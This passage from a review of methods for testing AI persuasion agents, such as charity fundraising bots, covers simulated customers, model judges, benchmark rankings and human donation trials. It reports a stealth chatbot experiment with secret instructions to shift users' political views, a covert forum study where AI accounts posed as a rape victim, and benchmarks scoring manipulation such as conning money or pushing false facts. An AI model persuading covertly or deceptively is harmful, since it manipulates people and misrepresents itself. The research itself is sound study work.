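The simulation overstated the ordinary prompt's success by 29 percentage points but GDP-Zero's by only six, which made the weakest agent look much closer to the others. The simulated and human rankings of the eight agents were still fairly similar, with a correlation of about 0.7. But the human results came from five volunteers from the researchers' own group and their academic colleagues, who had 12 conversations with each agent. Each human success rate could easily be off by 12 points.

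Better evidence comes from people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used records of 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents seeking matches for their adult children. Of these customers, 793 paid. For a sample of 374 conversations, Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the beginning of the real conversation, and had it write the customer's next reply. A model then classified the real and simulated replies by how close the customer seemed to buying.

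Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real replies resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of real replies seemed to consider a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The error was especially large after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated replies but only 45% of real ones seemed to consider a purchase, so a planner trained with this simulator would learn to pitch too often.

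Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This brought its average level of interest close to that of real customers, but simulated non-buyers were still too keen and simulated buyers were now too reluctant. Chen concludes that prompting cannot solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic, because the simulator doesn't know who will eventually buy, whereas a real customer's reply may already hint at the decision. Even a perfect simulator's replies would therefore fall somewhere between those of buyers and non-buyers. The instruction is still worth including, since it corrected most of the average error.

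### Taking people at their word

A model judge can also take persuadees' polite words too literally. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied records of 42 people playing a game with AI agents. In each round, a player could talk to the agent before choosing whether to cooperate with it or betray it for a higher payoff. When players said they would cooperate, they betrayed the agent 27.6% of the time.

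Eight language models predicted the players' choices, first from the players' earlier choices alone and then with the conversation added. Reading the conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% when players kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they did not. A judge that treats "I'd be happy to donate" as a donation is likely to make the same mistake, although a game against an AI differs from a request for charity.

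### When the same model writes and judges

ChatGPT rated GDP-Zero's replies above those of human crowdworkers acting as persuaders about 90% of the time, but it had also written GDP-Zero's replies. Yu and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might favour its own text and lack a robust standard of persuasiveness. GDP-Zero's replies may have been more persuasive, but ChatGPT could also have rated them higher because of their style.

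This test also had a ceiling effect. The win rate was about the same whether the agent ran no search, five simulations or 50, so the test gave almost no information about the value of planning.

*Ask or Answer* (2026) compares a model judge with human raters on dialogues that respond to health misinformation. The judge's quality score matched the human consensus exactly in 73% of samples and was within half a point in 87%. Three annotators also rated how well the simulated users reflected their assigned health knowledge and beliefs, and 76% scored 4 or 5. These ratings help assess whether a simulator follows its instructions, but they don't establish that real people with the same beliefs would reply the same way.

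### Nine methods and seven winners

The choice of test can matter even when the persuadee and judge stay the same. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) used adapted versions of nine published methods to rank the same 15 language models. GPT-4.1-mini played every persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one.

| What the model had to do | What determined its score | Type |
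|---|---|---|
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in the persuadee's stated intention | Rational |
| Win support for an opinion | Change in the persuadee's rating | Rational |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | Judge's comparison with GPT-4's justification | Rational |
| Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt | Rational, though the prompt offers manipulative strategies |
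| Make a text more persuasive | Program trained on human judgements | Rational |
| Convince a persuadee of a false fact | The persuadee's answer to a question | Manipulative |
| Con a persuadee out of money | Dollars given | Manipulative |
| Get a persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | Share of games won | Manipulative |
| Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Change in the other agents' answers | Manipulative |

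Seven models came first on at least one method. The debate method gave unreliable scores. The average rank correlation between the other eight methods was only 0.25, and it was 0.00 among the five most advanced models. The methods mostly ranked the smallest models low, which doesn't much help a designer choose between leading models.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement, because the researchers scored a refusal as zero persuasion. Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational methods but in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative ones. It refused every codeword game, for example. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

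Some models refused less openly. When GPT-5.6-Sol had to argue for false facts, it corrected them in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs that did support the false fact, it convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A very persuasive model can therefore score low on a manipulative task because it usually declines to manipulate.

The rankings from the five rational methods were more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.56, but part of this similarity reflects the models' general ability. The ranking for winning support for an opinion correlated at 0.90 with the models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so it adds little to what a designer could learn from those tests.

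Changing the simulated persuadee could also change how the models ranked. In the meat test, the rankings for an easily persuaded character and a resistant one had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do slightly worse with the other. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the persuadee model on two other methods, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Replacing the judge barely changed the rankings for justifications and codewords (correlations of 0.97 or higher) but changed the ranking for harmless requests more (0.73).

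### A simulated persuadee with explicit beliefs

An ordinary simulator has no separate record of what its character believes. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built one that does, using a Bayesian network to represent how the probabilities of related beliefs depend on one another. For example, the network for the claim that social media are making people stupid might include the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. The researchers built networks for 27 claims, with an average of 3.45 beliefs each.

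The simulator responds to each of the persuader's messages in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It estimates which beliefs each argument concerns, which way it pushes them, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities in the network. Relevant arguments have more effect, as do those that use the kind of appeal to which the character is most susceptible.
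3. A language model writes the character's reply, using the updated beliefs, the arguments and the conversation so far.

The program updates the beliefs before the model writes anything, so a polite reply doesn't by itself count as a change of mind.

Moore and colleagues also studied how people's beliefs change. Their main comparison of persuasive and neutral conversations included 171 people, but they didn't compare their belief-tracing simulator with all of them. To test how human the simulator seemed, they had GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations with people, 50 with the belief-tracing simulator and 50 with an ordinary simulator, along with the beliefs reported after each message. GPT-5.4 rated the belief-tracing simulator at 81.3 out of 100, real people at 80.0 and the ordinary simulator at 64.7. These ratings show only that the belief-tracing simulator seemed human to one model judge, and a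 smaller model from the same family as the judge wrote the simulator's replies.

A stricter test used 76 people who had discussed a single claim. The researchers started each simulator with beliefs like those of a particular person and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of other people who had started in a similar position. The average error was nearly the same for both simulators, at 0.143 for the belief-tracing one and 0.145 for an ordinary one on a scale from 0 to 1. Using another person's answers as the prediction gave an error of 0.151.

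The belief-tracing simulator's clearest advantage was its response to bad arguments. In a further test of six persuaders, one only repeated that the claim was true or false. It ranked last with the belief-tracing simulator, but second with the ordinary simulator and first with a version that had the network described in its prompt, ahead of several leading language models. Moore and colleagues did not test this persuader on people, but a planner trained with either of the other simulators could learn that repetition works better than giving reasons.

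A designer would have to build a new network for each request, and the published networks cover debate topics instead of donations. Those networks also leave out trust in the speaker, which probably matters when a charity asks for money.

### What to check in a simulated result

Simulation is most useful for discarding weak versions of an agent before people talk to it. Even when it is used this way, a reader should ask five questions about the test.

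1. Did a different model play the persuadee? The persuader, persuadee and judge should ideally come from different developers. The order of the agents should also stay much the same when another model takes over as the persuadee.
2. Could the persuadee refuse and leave? The instructions should allow this, and the transcripts should include curt refusals and abandoned conversations. If every character stays to the last turn, the test can't show whether the agent knows when to stop.
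3. Did the test separate private belief from politeness? The persuadee model can answer questions outside the conversation, as in PROBE-RPO's training, or choose an amount after the persuader has gone. A donation test should report how many characters promised money and then gave none.
4. Did anyone compare the simulation with people? The most useful comparison gives the same agents to both and reports the success rates side by side. If the simulation favours some agents more than others, subtracting a fixed number of points from every score won't correct it.
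5. Was there room for the scores to differ? The test should include a deliberately weak persuader, such as one that only repeats its request. If that persuader succeeds 90% of the time, a score of 95% for the new agent means very little.

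## Testing with people and real money

A simulated persuadee's pledge can be any amount because no real money is involved. To find out whether an agent raises money, researchers have to test it on people who could keep the money instead. They must also decide what to compare the agent with, what to count as success, how long to follow participants and whom to recruit.

A neutral control group shows how much the agent adds, and a group who talk to a canvasser or read a leaflet shows whether it beats what the charity already uses. To test whether the agent's way of choosing strategies helps, researchers also need a group who talk to the same language model with a simpler way of choosing.

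### Promises and payments

Asking people whether they intend to donate is cheaper than collecting donations, but their answers may not match what they give. In the labelled part of PersuasionForGood, Wang and colleagues counted 236 persuadees who agreed to donate during the conversation. When these people later entered an amount in private, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said and seven gave more.

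The paper reports the 88 people as 43% and the 22 people as 11%, but out of 236 they are 37% and 9%. The printed percentages would fit a total of about 205, so the total may be wrong. Either way, more than a third of those who agreed to donate gave nothing.

Broken promises matter more when people break them at different rates for different agents. Some people promise money just to end an awkward conversation, and a pushy agent may collect more of these promises. Suppose that 60% of people who talk to a pushy agent promise to donate and half of them pay, while 45% of people who talk to a patient agent promise to donate and four-fifths of them pay. The pushy agent gets more promises, but the patient one gets donations from 36% of people instead of 30%.

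### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against expert human persuaders in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, published in June 2026 and later revised. In three of the paper's four experiments, persuaders argued for positions on British political issues, such as raising the state pension age. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation.

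The researchers tried hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. A third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

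| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and no human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

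The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited its message length and speed to human levels. Elite debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. For a restricted version of the AI, the researchers adjusted the target length daily until messages averaged about 51 words, and they delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. This version's effect was almost identical to that of the coached debaters, and any difference was plausibly less than two points either way.

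This result suggests that much of the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available. The restricted version had limits on both speed and length, so the result does not separate their effects. It also concerns political attitudes, and nobody has repeated the test with donations. Designers comparing two planners should check reply length first, since a planner that encourages longer messages may win for that reason alone.

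### Real donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus after a conversation and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers randomly assigned 1,528 people to talk with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 to talk with one of 18 canvassers. The other 341 chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

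Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised it by 6.6%. Because the bonus was £1, one percentage point is worth one penny per conversation:

| | Extra donated per conversation | Extra per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | £213 |
| Canvassers | 6.6p | £66 |
| Difference | 14.7p | £147 |

The June version of the paper reported smaller effects, 17.2p for the AI and 6.4p for the canvassers, and described the AI as nearly three times as effective. The plausible range for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8p, partly because the control group was small. Any ratio of the two effects is therefore uncertain, and the difference in pence is a safer summary. In the same version, the share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about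 13p more on average.

These sums are too small to show that either method would pay for itself. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour. In that time a canvasser could hold about six conversations, which would have raised about 40p more than neutral chats. In its earlier work for the charity, the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that a test with fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donation decisions. The objection is fair, because people may readily give away a bonus they have just received but think much harder about a monthly payment from their own bank account.

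The setting also differed from the canvassers' usual work. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and in a text chat they lost whatever they normally gain from their voice and presence. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better face to face. The people being persuaded did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would raise if it disclosed that it was an AI, as a charity's agent should. A charity would also have to check the AI's factual claims.

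### The donation test did not test strategy selection

The researchers chose Claude's strategy before the experiment began. They told it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, because similar information had worked in the petition trial. The canvassers could argue as they liked. The experiment compared one model following one preset strategy with 18 people from one firm. It cannot show whether Claude would have raised more by choosing a strategy at each turn, or whether another preset strategy would have done as well.

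Persuadees rated their partner on statements covering seven strategies, including help with planning when and how to act, and gave Claude higher scores than the canvassers on all seven. These ratings suggest that Claude may have gone beyond its instructions by using the six strategies other than help with planning. But people who enjoyed a conversation, or had just decided to donate, may also rate everything about their partner more highly. Someone would have to label the strategies in the transcripts to tell these explanations apart.

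A proper test of selection would use the same model in every group. One group would talk to a version with the best preset strategy, another to a version whose selector chooses a strategy at each turn, and a third to a version that picks permitted strategies at random. If the random version does as well as the selector, the benefit comes from variety rather than from how the selector chooses.

Such a test would need far more people than a contest between AI and canvassers, because the differences are likely to be smaller. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

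*n* = 16σ² / *d*²

where σ is the standard deviation of the donations and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the standard deviation is 40p, a gap of 14.7p requires about 120 people per group, but a gap of 3p requires about 2,850. The human test of DiPS, the wildfire program, had only 54 conversations per operator, so it could have detected only a very large benefit from choosing styles.

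### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to a follow-up survey, which they had not planned in advance. Typically about four and a half months after their conversation, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on this new decision.

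Changes in attitude lasted only slightly better. The AI's effect on political views fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, about 15% of the original effect, at follow-up, typically five to ten months later. Human persuaders' effects also faded, so the decline does not seem specific to AI.

Other studies that followed up sooner have found more persistent effects. Linch notes that the fall in conspiracy belief reported by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) lasted at least two months. These studies differ in topic as well as timing, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly any one effect fades.

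How much it matters that a persuasive effect fades depends on the goal. A donation, vaccination or successful evacuation remains useful after the person has forgotten the conversation. But a charity that wants people to give every year cannot assume that one good conversation will produce later gifts. It would have to measure what people give at the next appeal. They might give less if the agent only got them to donate sooner, or made them feel they had done their share.

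### An eight-week field experiment

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion during ordinary use of a chatbot. The researchers built an assistant with web search and other common features. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

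The assistant had secret instructions to argue against the views of 1,422 people on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant. At the end, 632 of these people were assigned to one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a typical survey experiment.

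Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. On a ballot proposal, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the message. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested questions to the assistant to create more chances to mention it. When they adjusted for people who had not received the message, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

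The stealth conversations also contained little about basic income, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming it, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. People gave their views straight after the overt conversation, but much of the stealth group's exposure had happened days or weeks before the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a natural opening for the topic within a day of that survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and people with recent openings may differ from others, but the pattern is consistent with the fading in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues.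 Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so the experiment doesn't show how long the overt conversation's larger effect lasted.

Users noticed the bias, even though the assistant was restrained. The stealth group rated it more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment, but they were earning $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

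Few people have firm opinions about basic income, and the study's payments kept participants using the assistant, so a company might achieve even less on a more familiar issue. But the models had cautious instructions and no extra training in persuasion, so a company willing to risk discovery might achieve more.

A prosocial agent should not hide its aim in any case. In the experiment, the overt conversation changed people's views even though they clearly recognised it as an attempt to persuade them, which is encouraging for designers who accept this principle.

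### Who agrees to take part

The field experiment also shows how much volunteers can differ from people who ignore an invitation, a difference that random assignment doesn't remove. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three American states, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Of the people they randomised, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in those states.

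Regular survey participants may be especially easy to persuade. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested overt conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One model moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and another by about 0.82, compared with 0.36 among the voters who later used the assistant. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a charity would be wise to expect a smaller effect on its own visitors than on paid participants, and to test the agent on those visitors before relying on it.

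### Why so little AI persuasion is visible outside studies

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasive effects of AI in experiments haven't shown up elsewhere. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of that spending but lost heavily, and their opponents did better than polls had predicted. Tadepalli adds that the five covert influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained little or no real audience.

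The election result is weak evidence about dialogue agents because advertisements cannot respond to objections, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. In a more relevant example, a campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Participants in experiments, by contrast, are paid to read and answer long messages.

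In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) writes that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder. Simon cites an estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI conversation costs very little to run, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money spent on AI persuasion would go towards reaching people.

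Experiments can also understate what AI can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Linch describes a covert study on r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The AI ranked at about the 98th percentile of human users for persuasiveness. The same model had reached about the 78th in an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors rated written arguments. The forum accounts lied about who they were, for example by posing as a rape victim, so an honest agent could not copy them. The forum's users had also asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

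The experimental results and the sceptics' doubts can therefore both be correct, since an AI may be very persuasive once someone is talking to it and still have little influence overall because few people start or continue the conversation. The vaccination trials in China and Argentina found increases in bookings or vaccinations outside the usual paid survey. In both, the chatbot helped with a practical decision that people already faced, whereas a charity contacting strangers has a harder task.

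To judge an agent's practical value, a charity should count donations per person invited as well as per conversation. Suppose it texts 1,000 people, 1.7% reply, and each conversation raises 21.3p more than a neutral chat, as in the Save the Children experiment. The campaign would raise about £3.62 extra. A better invitation that doubled the reply rate would double that sum if the new participants were just as generous. To achieve the same gain, a better strategy selector would have to double the extra amount raised per conversation.
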